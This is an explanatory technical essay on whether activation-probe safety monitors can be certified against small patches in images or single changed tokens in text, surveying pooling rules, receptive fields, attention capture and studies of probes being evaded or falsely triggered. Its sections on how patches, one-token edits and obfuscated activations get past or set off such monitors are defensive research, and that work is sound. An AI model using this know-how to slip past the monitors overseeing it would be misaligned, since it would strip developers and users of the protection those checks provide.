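# Can safety monitors that read a model's internal features be certified against small localized input changes?

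## What is a feature-based safety monitor, and what would it mean to certify one?

A feature-based safety monitor is a classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers from which the network computes its answer, and decides whether to raise a safety alarm. It builds on two older lines of research. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes, which are small classifiers on a network's activations. In 2018, formal-methods researchers recorded which neurons switched on for a network's training data and flagged any later input with an unfamiliar on-off pattern. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes this method and its successors.

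Companies have since deployed such monitors in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to guard against cyber misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" on two of the three models in that family. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check determines whether to block or resume it.

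An attacker may control only a small part of the input, such as a sticker within view of a camera or a paragraph on a web page that an assistant reads. Certifying a feature-based monitor against such an attacker means proving that nothing the attacker could put in that part of the input would change the monitor's output.

### From activations to an alarm

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, usually keep the order of the input. An image network produces one vector of activations for each position on a coarse grid over the picture (together, a feature map), and a language model produces one for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The vector at a single position is a local feature, written h below.

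A linear probe consists of a vector w, with one weight for each entry of h, and a constant b. To compute its score, w·h + b, the probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b. With h = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Many probes first pass the score through the sigmoid function, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1 (a score of 1 becomes about 0.73) without changing how inputs rank. Training sets w and b so that unsafe examples score high and safe ones low. The choice of τ then trades off missed detections (no alarm on an unsafe input) against false alarms (an alarm on a safe one).

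A monitor must make one decision from an input's many local features, so it has to pool them. It can take the mean of the local scores, which for a linear probe equals the score of the mean feature, or it can take the maximum. It can also read only the last token, assuming the language model has gathered the relevant information there. A fourth option is attention, a weighted average in which each position's weight is proportional to exp(q·h), where q is a second learned vector, so the weights depend on the features themselves. The choice can change the decision. Four tokens with scores 0, 0, 4 and 0 have a mean of 1, a maximum of 4 and a last-token score of 0, so with a threshold of τ = 2, only the maximum of these three raises an alarm. Pooling is also the step at which a small region of the input can gain a large influence on the result.

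Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, study vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Their monitor averages the activations of all input tokens at one layer, applies a linear probe and a sigmoid, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the threshold τ. The alarm switches on a correction that weakens one internal feature associated with attacks. They set τ on separate data to keep false alarms below 2%. In simulated tasks with the robot model π0.5, the false-alarm rate stayed under 1%, and the probe detected 82% to 85% of attacks. This probe has an unusual target, since it detects whether an adversarial patch is present. *SAFE* (2025) is more typical. It combines a robot model's last-layer features into one vector and uses that to estimate whether the task is failing.

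McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Probes that used attention to combine activations across tokens did best on the development data. Those that averaged the activations came close, and those that used only the last token did consistently poorly. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, against 55% for the best monitor built from a whole language model. It also used around a million times less compute than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. The researchers therefore see probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases on, much as OpenAI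 uses them.

The ranking of pooling methods differs across settings. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many false alarms on very long prompts, so they switched to maximum-based pooling, which keeps a long harmless text from obscuring a short harmful passage.

### The patch threat model

A proof about attacks needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do, which security researchers call a threat model. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, a defense for image classifiers, write the one for patches as

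x' = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x.

Here x is the original input and x' is the attacked one. The mask r has the same shape as x, with ones inside a contiguous region and zeros elsewhere, z is any content, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. So x' equals x outside the region and can be anything inside it. The defender knows how large the region can be but not where it is. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the set of all inputs that an attacker can reach from x using any allowed region. We call this set A(x).

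The set is too large to test exhaustively. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 32 by 32 patch covers about 2% of the area and fits in 37,249 positions. The patch has 1,024 pixels, each with three color channels of 256 levels, so the number of ways to fill it at each position has more than 7,000 digits. For text, r marks a run of tokens, and the equation applies unchanged if the attacker overwrites that run. Inserting new text shifts everything after it, which requires a different definition.

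Much of the work on provable robustness concerns norm-bounded attacks, in which x' may be any input within a distance ε of x. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, concentrates on these attacks. Under the most common choice of distance, the attacker may alter every pixel in the picture, but each by less than ε. A patch attacker, who might put a white sticker on a dark sign, must leave about 98% of the picture alone but may change the rest in any way. A proof of robustness to one kind of attack therefore does not cover the other.

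The patch attacker is arguably the more practical of the two, since a patch can be printed. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, gives the example of stickers that make a vision model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The survey counted 17 certified defenses against patches. Newer ones, including *CertMask* and *MRCert*, use the same threat model.

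### What a certificate proves

Let m(x) be the monitor's output on x, either alarm or silence. A certificate for x is a proof that m(x') = m(x) for every x' in A(x). As Xiang and colleagues stress, the difficulty is covering every x' in A(x). A defense without a proof has at best withstood the attacks already tried, and a later attack designed to defeat it may succeed.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safeguards across many different requests, and reduced the success rate of the best one it had found to zero. The UK AI Security Institute, which knew more about the safeguards than a real attacker would, still found new universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected more. These attacks targeted the whole stack of safeguards, not just the activation classifiers,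 and they were not patches. Certificates are supposed to end this pattern, in which a defense passes its developer's tests and then fails against new attacks, but only for attacks within their threat model.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows how far apart the two standards can be. The experiment tested PatchCleanser, a 2022 defense that classifies a picture repeatedly under different masks, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained network, the defended system classified 72.8% of signs correctly under an actual patch attack, but the proof succeeded for only 1.7% of signs. After the network was trained on masked images, the figures rose to 80.9% and 53.5%. The attack targeted the undefended network, so a patch optimized against the defense itself might well cause more errors.

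Part of such a gap, however, comes from the method of proof rather than from real weakness. A proof can fail because a successful attack exists or because the method is too coarse to rule one out. Li and colleagues therefore treat attack results as overestimates of robustness and certificates as underestimates.

To illustrate the measures, suppose someone has run the monitor on ten images, five unsafe and five safe, attempted a proof for each image, and tried one known attack.

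| Image | Truth | Monitor's output | Proof that no patch changes it | Output under the known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | alarm | yes | alarm |
| 2 | unsafe | alarm | yes | alarm |
| 3 | unsafe | alarm | yes | alarm |
| 4 | unsafe | alarm | no | silence |
| 5 | unsafe | silence | yes | silence |
| 6 | safe | silence | yes | silence |
| 7 | safe | silence | yes | silence |
| 8 | safe | silence | no | silence |
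| 9 | safe | silence | no | silence |
| 10 | safe | alarm | no | alarm |

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the monitor gets right. Here it is 80%, with errors on images 5 and 10. Certified accuracy is the share that the monitor gets right and provably keeps right under every allowed attack. Here it is 50%, from images 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. Image 5 has a proof but does not count, because the answer it proves stable is wrong. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because it only counts inputs that the monitor gets right without an attack. Under the known attack the monitor is right on seven images, so its accuracy against the worst possible patches is between 50% and 70%, depending on images 8 and 9, which remain undecided.

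A certificate differs from the statistical guarantees that some monitors already have. According to *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), developers of robot failure detectors often calibrate the alarm threshold on recorded runs to obtain a probabilistic guarantee. These guarantees generally hold for new runs that resemble the recorded ones, but an attacker deliberately chooses an input unlike those in the recorded runs.

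### Silencing the alarm and setting it off

An attacker can try to cause a missed detection, by patching an unsafe input so that its pooled score falls to τ or below, or a false alarm, by patching a safe input so that its score rises above τ. To rule out a missed detection, the defender must prove that the lowest score anywhere in A(x) is above τ. Ruling out a false alarm requires proving that the highest score in A(x) does not exceed τ. These proofs concern separate inputs, and a monitor can have one without the other. For example, a monitor that flags every input is certified against missed detections but raises a false alarm on every safe input.

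More realistic monitors can also be easier to certify on unsafe inputs than on safe ones. Suppose a monitor uses maximum pooling with τ = 1 and, for simplicity, a patch controls exactly one local score. An unsafe input with scores 0.2, 2.5, 2.1 and 0.1 has a certificate, because at least one score above 1 remains whichever score the attacker controls. A safe input with scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 has none, because the attacker can raise any one score above 1. In the table, the monitor is correct and certified on three of the five unsafe images but only two of the five safe ones, a difference that is lost when the results are combined into a single figure of 50%.

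False alarms can also do harm. When Horiba and colleagues ran their correction all the time, as would happen if the alarm never stopped, the share of tasks that π0.5 completed without any attack fell from 54.4% to 35.2%. For language models, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of a later model, acknowledges that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can use it for sabotage, and operators who tire of false alarms may raise the threshold.

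Both proofs also assume that the patched input x' has the same correct answer as x. This is reasonable for a sticker in the corner of a street scene. It fails if the inserted text is itself the harmful request, because proving that the monitor raises no warning would then prove that it misses the request. It also fails for Horiba and colleagues' probe, whose correct answer changes when a patch is present. Such cases would need certified detection, which guarantees that every harmful patch triggers a warning, rather than certified recovery, which guarantees the correct answer despite the patch.

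### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers the monitor's output only under the stated threat model, so attacks and accidents outside that model, even trivial ones, remain possible. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts and tested probes that detect malicious requests. With a typo in every second word, a last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected about 7 percentage points fewer malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a small neural network with mean pooling detected about 17 points fewer. A patch certificate would not have covered these typos, because they were spread over the whole message and did not fit into one short run of tokens.

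A certificate also does not show that the monitor measures the right thing. When David and colleagues tested their probes on datasets left out of training, the chance that a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one fell from 99.8% to between 81% and 92%, with no typos or attacks involved. A probe that has learned the quirks of its training data can still be stable against patches. This problem is also hard to notice in operation, because a running system has no correct answers to compare with and, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the specification of what counts as safe is usually incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, decide which conversations were high-stakes and checked samples by hand. A certificate for their probe would hold whether or not those labels match what an operator means by "high-stakes".

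## Why can a small patch change the representation of a whole image?

A patch that covers 3% of a picture can change a network's summary of the whole picture for two reasons. The first is contamination. An attacker may influence every local feature whose receptive field (the part of the input that can affect it) overlaps the patch, so if receptive fields are large, one small patch contaminates many features. The second is insecure pooling, which lets a few extreme local values outweigh all the rest when the network combines them. A defender can shrink the receptive fields or change the pooling rule, but doing only one leaves the other problem unsolved.

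### The PatchGuard experiment

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured both effects on ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which computes each local feature from a small neighborhood in the layer below. It averages its final local features and applies a linear layer to get one score per class. As with a linear probe, the score of the mean feature equals the mean of the local scores. Each position therefore has its own prediction, and a researcher can see which of these predictions a patch has changed.

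The experiment used 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the validation sets of ImageNette (ten of those classes) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes of very small pictures). For each picture, the researchers tried five random locations for a patch covering 3% of the pixels. At each location, they adjusted the patch over 500 steps to push the network away from the correct class, and kept the best result.

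| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions without a patch | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions with a patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong predictions for the whole image with a patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

Contamination causes the increase in local errors. On ImageNette, a patch on 3% of the pixels spoiled the predictions at about 41% of the positions. But contamination alone does not explain the last row. With the patch in place, 44% of ImageNette's local predictions were still correct, yet the network misclassified nearly every image (a few of which it would have misclassified anyway). Plots of the local scores showed that the patch had produced extremely large values for the wrong class. When the scores are averaged, a minority of such values is enough to change the network's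 prediction. The study then built a defense from small receptive fields and a safer pooling rule.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) later used the same identity, that the image's score is the mean of its local scores, to follow an attack step by step. It altered a picture over 20 steps until a classifier labeled it "sombrero", and recorded the prediction at every position along the way. The attack flipped the predictions at particular positions until they outweighed the correct evidence in the mean, rather than pushing all positions evenly toward the new class. This single example supports the account of how pooling turns local errors into a global one. It does not show how far a patch's effect reaches, because the attack changed the whole picture slightly rather than one region strongly.

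### Counting the contaminated features

For a convolutional network, a short calculation bounds that reach. Consider one side of the image. Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of a receptive field, and s the stride, which is the distance in pixels from one receptive field to the next. Field number i covers the pixels from i·s to i·s + r − 1, and a patch that starts at pixel a covers those from a to a + p − 1. The two overlap exactly when i·s lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, so the number of multiples of s in it is at most

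⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is PatchGuard's bound on the contaminated features per side.

A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image. In BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, each feature has a receptive field of r = 17 pixels, and the stride between features is s = 8 pixels. The patch can therefore affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features per side, or 36 in all. The feature map has 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so at most 5.3% of the features are affected.

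ResNet-50 has r = 483 and s = 32, which gives a bound of 514/32, rounded up to 17 positions per side. The feature map has only 7 positions per side, so the patch can contaminate the whole map. Each receptive field extends 241 pixels in every direction from its center, more than the width of the image, so every feature depends on every pixel. A smaller patch would not help, since even a single pixel gives a bound of 16.

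Designers have a reason to accept this because, according to *PatchCURE* (2023), larger receptive fields normally make a network more accurate, given enough training data.

A patch can lie inside a feature's receptive field and still have little influence on that feature. In a two-layer network where each layer combines three neighboring cells, an output cell depends on five input cells, but the middle one reaches it by three routes and each of the outermost ones by only one. With three layers, the seven input cells have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. PatchGuard's appendix explains that the center's advantage grows exponentially with depth. This helps explain why a patch that could reach all of ResNet-50's features on ImageNet made only about a quarter more of the local predictions incorrect. In a proof, however, every contaminated feature counts unless there is also a bound on how far the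 attacker can move it.

### How attention spreads a patch

A vision transformer has no neighborhoods of this kind. It cuts the image into square tiles (also called "patches" in the literature), often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image then gives 196 tokens. By the formula with r = s = 16, a 32-pixel patch can overlap up to three tiles per side, so it contaminates at most 9 of the 196 tokens at the start.

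One layer of attention is enough to contaminate the rest. From each token the layer computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then updates token i with a weighted sum over all tokens j,

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d),

d is the length of the query vector, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i. An exponential is never zero, so every token receives a contribution from every other, including those under the patch. The receptive field has grown to the size of the image in a single step.

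The attacker can also partly control the size of that contribution. If all 196 exponents are equal, each token has a weight of about 0.5%. If the patch raises one token's exponent by 8, that token's weight rises to e⁸/(e⁸ + 195), or about 94%. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) described attacks that raise one token's weight for all queries at once, so that every token in the image draws mainly on a token the attacker controls. Patches covering 0.5% of the input, the area of a single tile, reduced some vision transformers' accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) had found that natural damage to a tile, such as noise or blur, has little effect through the same mechanism, so resistance to such damage was a poor guide to resistance to attacks.

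Later models have not removed the problem. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) still bases its proposed defense on this capture of attention. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), printed-style patches caused a classifier built on DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025, to miss 65% of the people in the test images. Yet *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches from an existing collection succeeded on 46% of images against the convolutional network ResNet-18 and on under 1% against two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. The most likely explanation is that these patches were not optimized for those transformers, whereas the 2025 experiment generated patches for particular transformers. Even so, the existing patches succeeded on 11% of images against Swin-Tiny after the researchers added noise to the images. Low success with existing patches is weak evidence of what an attacker who knows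 the network can do.

A patch can influence every token after one layer without changing them all severely. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared each token's vector on clean and attacked images. In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction), and the disturbance grew in later layers. The features read by an early-layer monitor may therefore be less corrupted, but an attacker can still affect every token there.

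### What the class token and the registers collect

Many vision transformers add a class token, which corresponds to no tile and gathers information through attention. The classifier reads only this token, rather than an average of all the tokens. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether the class token's final vector can be treated as a weighted average of the tiles in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Larger versions of DINOv2 tend to store information about the whole image in tokens for dull background tiles, so developers had given some versions register tokens, extra tokens without a tile, to hold this information instead.

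Lappe and Giese split the class token's last attention step into a contribution from the tiles and one from the registers, and switched off each in turn. In the two smaller models (21 and 86 million parameters), the tiles alone reproduced the full result almost perfectly. In the two larger ones (300 million and 1.1 billion), the class token attended more to the registers, and a classifier that received only the tiles' contribution did poorly. A patch can thus affect the class token of a large model through registers that picked up its influence several layers earlier, and deleting the patch's tiles from the last attention step would not prevent this.

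Information also flows from the class token back to the tiles. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traced this flow through a large DINOv2 model on 100 images. At layer 15, some background tiles gave the class token up to 40% of their attention. A few layers later, the vectors of these tiles became abnormally long, and the class token began to attend to them heavily. Blocking the tiles' access to the class token cut the average length of those vectors from 523 to 124, which is good evidence that the access was a cause of the abnormal length. The experiment involved no attacker, but it suggests that a "local" feature from a late layer of such a model may mostly describe the image as a whole.

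Karjauv found a similar spread of information in Swin and MaxViT, two other networks that use attention. At least one position outside the main object predicted the object's class in 89% of ImageNet pictures for Swin and 90% for MaxViT. Covering the object reduced these figures to 36% and 38%, so most of those predictions had depended on it. For the three convolutional networks in the comparison, the figures were between 35% and 55% with the object visible and fell by less when it was covered.

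### How many corrupted scores does each pooling rule tolerate?

Suppose a monitor has 100 local scores and raises an alarm if the pooled score exceeds τ = 1. An unsafe image has sixty scores of 3 and forty of 0. Its mean is 1.8, and its maximum and median are both 3 (with 100 scores, the median is the average of the 50th and 51st in order), so all three rules raise the alarm. A safe image has a hundred scores of 0, so none of the rules raises the alarm. The table gives the smallest number of scores an attacker must control to prevent the alarm on the unsafe image and to trigger it on the safe one, first if a corrupted score can take any value and then if the monitor clips every score to the range from −5 to 5. The table also includes attention pooling and a trimmed mean, which discards the ten highest and ten lowest scores before averaging.

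| Pooling rule | Missed detection, any value | False alarm, any value | Missed detection, clipped | False alarm, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 10 | 21 |
| Maximum | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Median | 11 | 50 | 11 | 50 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| Attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the mean, changing one score can cause either error. The unsafe image's scores add up to 180. Changing a single 3 to −77 lowers the sum to 100 and the mean to 1, which no longer exceeds the threshold. On the safe image, one score above 100 sets off the alarm. Clipping removes such extreme values and makes the mean much harder to change.

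The maximum is far easier to trigger than to silence, as in the earlier example with four scores. The median resists false alarms better than missed detections, because the unsafe image has only ten more high scores than detection requires. After ten corruptions, the 50th-lowest score is 0 and the 51st is 3, so the median is still 1.5, but an eleventh corruption lowers it to 0.

Clipping scores does not protect attention pooling, because the attacker can increase a corrupted score's weight as well as change its value. If all weights start out equal, a corrupted score of −5 silences the alarm once its weight reaches about 12%, and a corrupted score of 5 triggers it once its weight exceeds 20%. A defender would have to limit the weights as well as the scores.

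Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the share of values that must be corrupt before the result can become arbitrarily wrong. *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023), a study of computers that learn together while some send false data, lists it as 0 for the mean, 0.5 for the median, and α for a trimmed mean that discards a share α of the values at each end. These figures are too optimistic for a monitor, because an attacker only needs to move the score across the threshold. In the example, changing 11% of the scores was enough to move the median across it.

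Whether these rules help depends on how many features the patch contaminates. In the BagNet-17 example, the patch contaminated between five and six features in every hundred. At that rate, the median, the trimmed mean and the clipped mean would all give the right answer on both images, while the plain mean could fail on either. With ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, the patch contaminates all hundred scores, and no rule in the table offers a guarantee. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) makes the same point about robots that combine several predictions of their next movement. Replacing the mean with the median protects against a minority of corrupted predictions, but if an attack shifts every prediction equally, the median shifts by the same amount.

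The ranking also depends on the threat model. For small disturbances spread over the whole image, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) recommends average pooling over maximum pooling. Disturbances that point in different directions partly cancel in a mean, especially when the feature map is large, whereas a maximum picks out the largest one. But a developer who chooses the mean for this reason can leave the monitor vulnerable to a small patch that produces one extreme score.

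### Small evidence disappears in the same average

Mean pooling can also fail without an attacker, because many low scores can dilute a few high ones. The median is no better, because if all 100 scores start at 0 and an unsafe object raises only 10 of them to 5, the median stays at 0.

In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured this dilution in five vision transformers. They took three readouts from each model: the class token, the mean of all tile tokens, and the mean of only the tile tokens overlapping the region of interest. They trained a linear probe on each readout and reported its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

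In the test on real lesions, radiologists had marked calcifications, nodules and masses with boxes. A typical calcification covered about 0.07% of the image. Across the five models and three kinds of lesion, the AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.86 for the class token, from 0.68 to 0.84 for the mean, and from 0.90 to 0.99 for the local readout. The network had encoded the lesions, but the global summaries had lost much of that information. The researchers attribute this loss to each of the N tokens contributing about 1/N to the summary, or 1/4096 for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image with 16-pixel tiles.

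The same study blurred a square of 4 by 4 pixels in otherwise unchanged X-rays. The class token and the mean both scored 0.500, no better than guessing, while the local readout scored at least 0.994. That score looks too high, because a ResNet-50 trained specifically on a small window around the blur reached only 0.685. The paper defines the local readout in terms of the blurred images, and if the unblurred images were averaged differently, the probe could have learned to recognize the averaging instead of the blur. The lesion test is more trustworthy because it compared lesions with healthy regions of equal size, although some of those regions may have been easy to distinguish because they were elsewhere in the body.

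A lesion and an adversarial patch have the same small share in a mean. The patch can still change the representation of the whole image because the attacker can choose content that produces extreme values or affects many tokens, and a lesion does neither. The local readout is not a ready solution because it relied on the radiologists' boxes to know where to look. Muthyala and colleagues therefore treat its results as an upper limit on what a system without that knowledge could achieve.

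There is also a trade-off between robustness and sensitivity. In the example above, up to 49 corrupted scores on a safe image cannot cause a false alarm if the monitor uses the median, but for the same reason it misses an unsafe object that affects only 49 scores. Using the maximum lets the monitor detect the smallest object, but a single corrupted score can trigger a false alarm. One compromise is to average within short windows and take the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues tried this for language-model probes, and Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention weights in windows of ten tokens. With plain averages, a window of ten, and scores clipped at 5, a false alarm on the safe image takes three corrupted scores in one window instead of one anywhere. This helps against scattered errors but gives little protection against a patch, because the features that a patch contaminates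 in a convolutional network lie side by side.

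## Do monitors built on internal features inherit this weakness?

The attacks in the last section mostly targeted classifiers. A feature-based monitor reads the same kind of activations and pools them by the same rules, so a small patch should be able to sway it too, but experiments are needed to show how far it shares this weakness. A patch that changes a network's answer may barely move the activations in the direction that the monitor measures. An attacker who wants to evade a monitor usually also needs the unsafe behavior to go ahead, and that may be hard to do while keeping the activations harmless-looking. The most relevant experiments change a small region of a real input, followed by those that change the input in other ways, and then those that edit the activations directly.

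### A patch in front of a robot's camera

The robot monitor of Horiba and colleagues, published in October 2026, is a close match because it averages activations over all input tokens and the attack is a patch in the camera image. The attack optimizes the patch to make the robot's predicted movements differ from the correct ones. Horiba and colleagues made one patch for the robot model π0.5 and another for SmolVLA, a smaller model, and reused each patch in all ten tasks of a simulated benchmark. In each run, the patch appeared three or ten times, for ten frames each time.

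The probe's training and test data came from 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same state, but only one included the patch. The probe learned to distinguish frames with a visible patch from frames without one, using the mean activations at layer 5 of π0.5's language model. In the main experiment, it detected more than 80% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1%, and 93% to 96% of its alarms were correct.

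In most cases, a patch in one part of the picture was enough to push the pooled score above the threshold. Averaging did not hide the patch, but the probe works only because the patch moves the average, so this result is less convincing evidence against the weakness than it may seem.

The detection rate was also measured against an attacker who does not know about the monitor, since the patches were optimized only for their effect on the robot's movements and not to evade the probe. The study used only one patch per model, so it gives little evidence of how the probe would handle a different patch.

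In a separate test, Horiba and colleagues tried simple substitutes for the patch. The π0.5 probe flagged every frame with the patch it had been trained on and every frame with a random-noise patch, but only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% of those with a black one. The most likely explanation is that the probe responds to a certain kind of busy texture, whether or not that texture disrupts the robot. If so, anyone with a sheet of printed noise could trigger the probe, and it might miss a harmful patch that lacks the texture.

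An ordinary, unoptimized picture of a robot gripper cut π0.5's success rate further than the optimized patch did, to 30.4% with three appearances and 4.4% with ten. The researchers trained a second probe to detect this picture. In the separate test, it caught every gripper patch but only 20% of the noise patches, with a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. Which patches a probe detects therefore depends heavily on the patch in its training data.

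The table shows the percentage of tasks the robots completed under the optimized patches. The columns differ in when the system applies its correction.

| Robot model and attack | No correction | When the probe raises an alarm | Exactly when the patch is visible | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 3 appearances | 46.8 | 49.2 | 52.2 | 9.4 |
| π0.5, 10 appearances | 26.0 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 16.2 |
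| SmolVLA, 3 appearances | 18.6 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| SmolVLA, 10 appearances | 6.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| π0.5, patch always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| SmolVLA, patch always visible | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Each of the first four rows is based on 500 runs per method. With that many runs, chance can easily produce a difference of two or three points, so only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% stands out. Without an attack, the probe-triggered correction did not harm π0.5 but lowered SmolVLA's success rate from 41.4% to 36.6%. When the patch stayed in view for the whole run, the correction did not help, even with perfect detection. A certificate for this monitor's alarm would therefore not guarantee that the robot recovers.

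In the robot study, the patch set off a false alarm. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error, in which a patch in the background of an image caused an image generator's safety checker to miss unsafe content. The checker judges each picture from a single pooled vector.

### One changed token

In text, the smallest patch is a single token. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how one token can affect the features that a monitor might read. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which lets researchers try to label each direction with a concept. Horiba and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that their correction weakens.

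The experiments covered three open-weight language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and texts of 5 to 30 tokens. An automated search replaced one token, or added one at the end, to change the dictionary features as much as possible. The researchers then compared which features were most active before and after the change. They read these features at the last token, after adding the words "The previous sentence is about" to the text, so a changed token could affect them only through attention.

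On harmful requests given to Google's Gemma2-9B, the original and changed texts shared only about 20% to 30% of their most active features. When the search aimed to imitate an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. In this targeted setting, the search could also switch more than 60% of the selected individual features on or off, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. Li, Srinivas and colleagues conclude that such features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

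But the linear probes they trained on the same models' activations, for example to recognize harmful requests or positive reviews, barely reacted. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the one-token changes raised the share of examples that a probe missed by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, with no increase in four of the twelve.

Part of the contrast comes from the measure. Small shifts in many activations can change the ranking of the most active features but may barely change the output of a linear probe, which adds up evidence along one direction. Even replacing a word with a synonym lowered the feature overlap to between 66% and 73%, although it switched none of the selected features on or off. A monitor that counts the top features would therefore be fragile even without an attacker.

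The probes' stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search targeted the dictionary features rather than the probes. In late 2024, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues reported in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that direct attacks could make probes for harmful content fail while the language models still gave harmful answers. Two detectors from 2026 have done better against attacks designed to evade them.

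### A detector that held up against informed attackers

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMShield*, built a detector that screens prompts before they reach a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. It reads the features of CLIP, a separate OpenAI model that maps pictures and text into a shared space of vectors. The detector takes CLIP's class token for the picture and its end-of-text token for the text, each of which summarizes its whole input. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens at a time, so the detector splits long texts into chunks and averages their vectors, giving more weight to chunks that resemble the others. A small neural network then classifies the combined picture and text vector as harmless or malicious.

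These pooled vectors separated the two classes well. On five malicious datasets not used in training, the detector let through at most 2.1% of prompts, and it accepted 96% to nearly 100% of harmless prompts from two further datasets. Testing on new datasets matters because good results on the training sources alone could have come from differences in style. Harmless and malicious prompts were 0.75 to 0.91 apart on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Two kinds of malicious prompt were even further apart, at 1.00, so the features reflect more than whether a prompt is malicious.

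Qi and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely and can change the text, the picture or both. Attacks designed only to evade the detector got 4.5% to 6.0% of prompts past it. The vision-language model gave a harmful answer to only 12% to 18% of those, so under 1% of attempts succeeded overall. Attacks that balanced evasion against harmfulness reached a 2.1% success rate. This supports the idea that evading a monitor can conflict with keeping an attack harmful.

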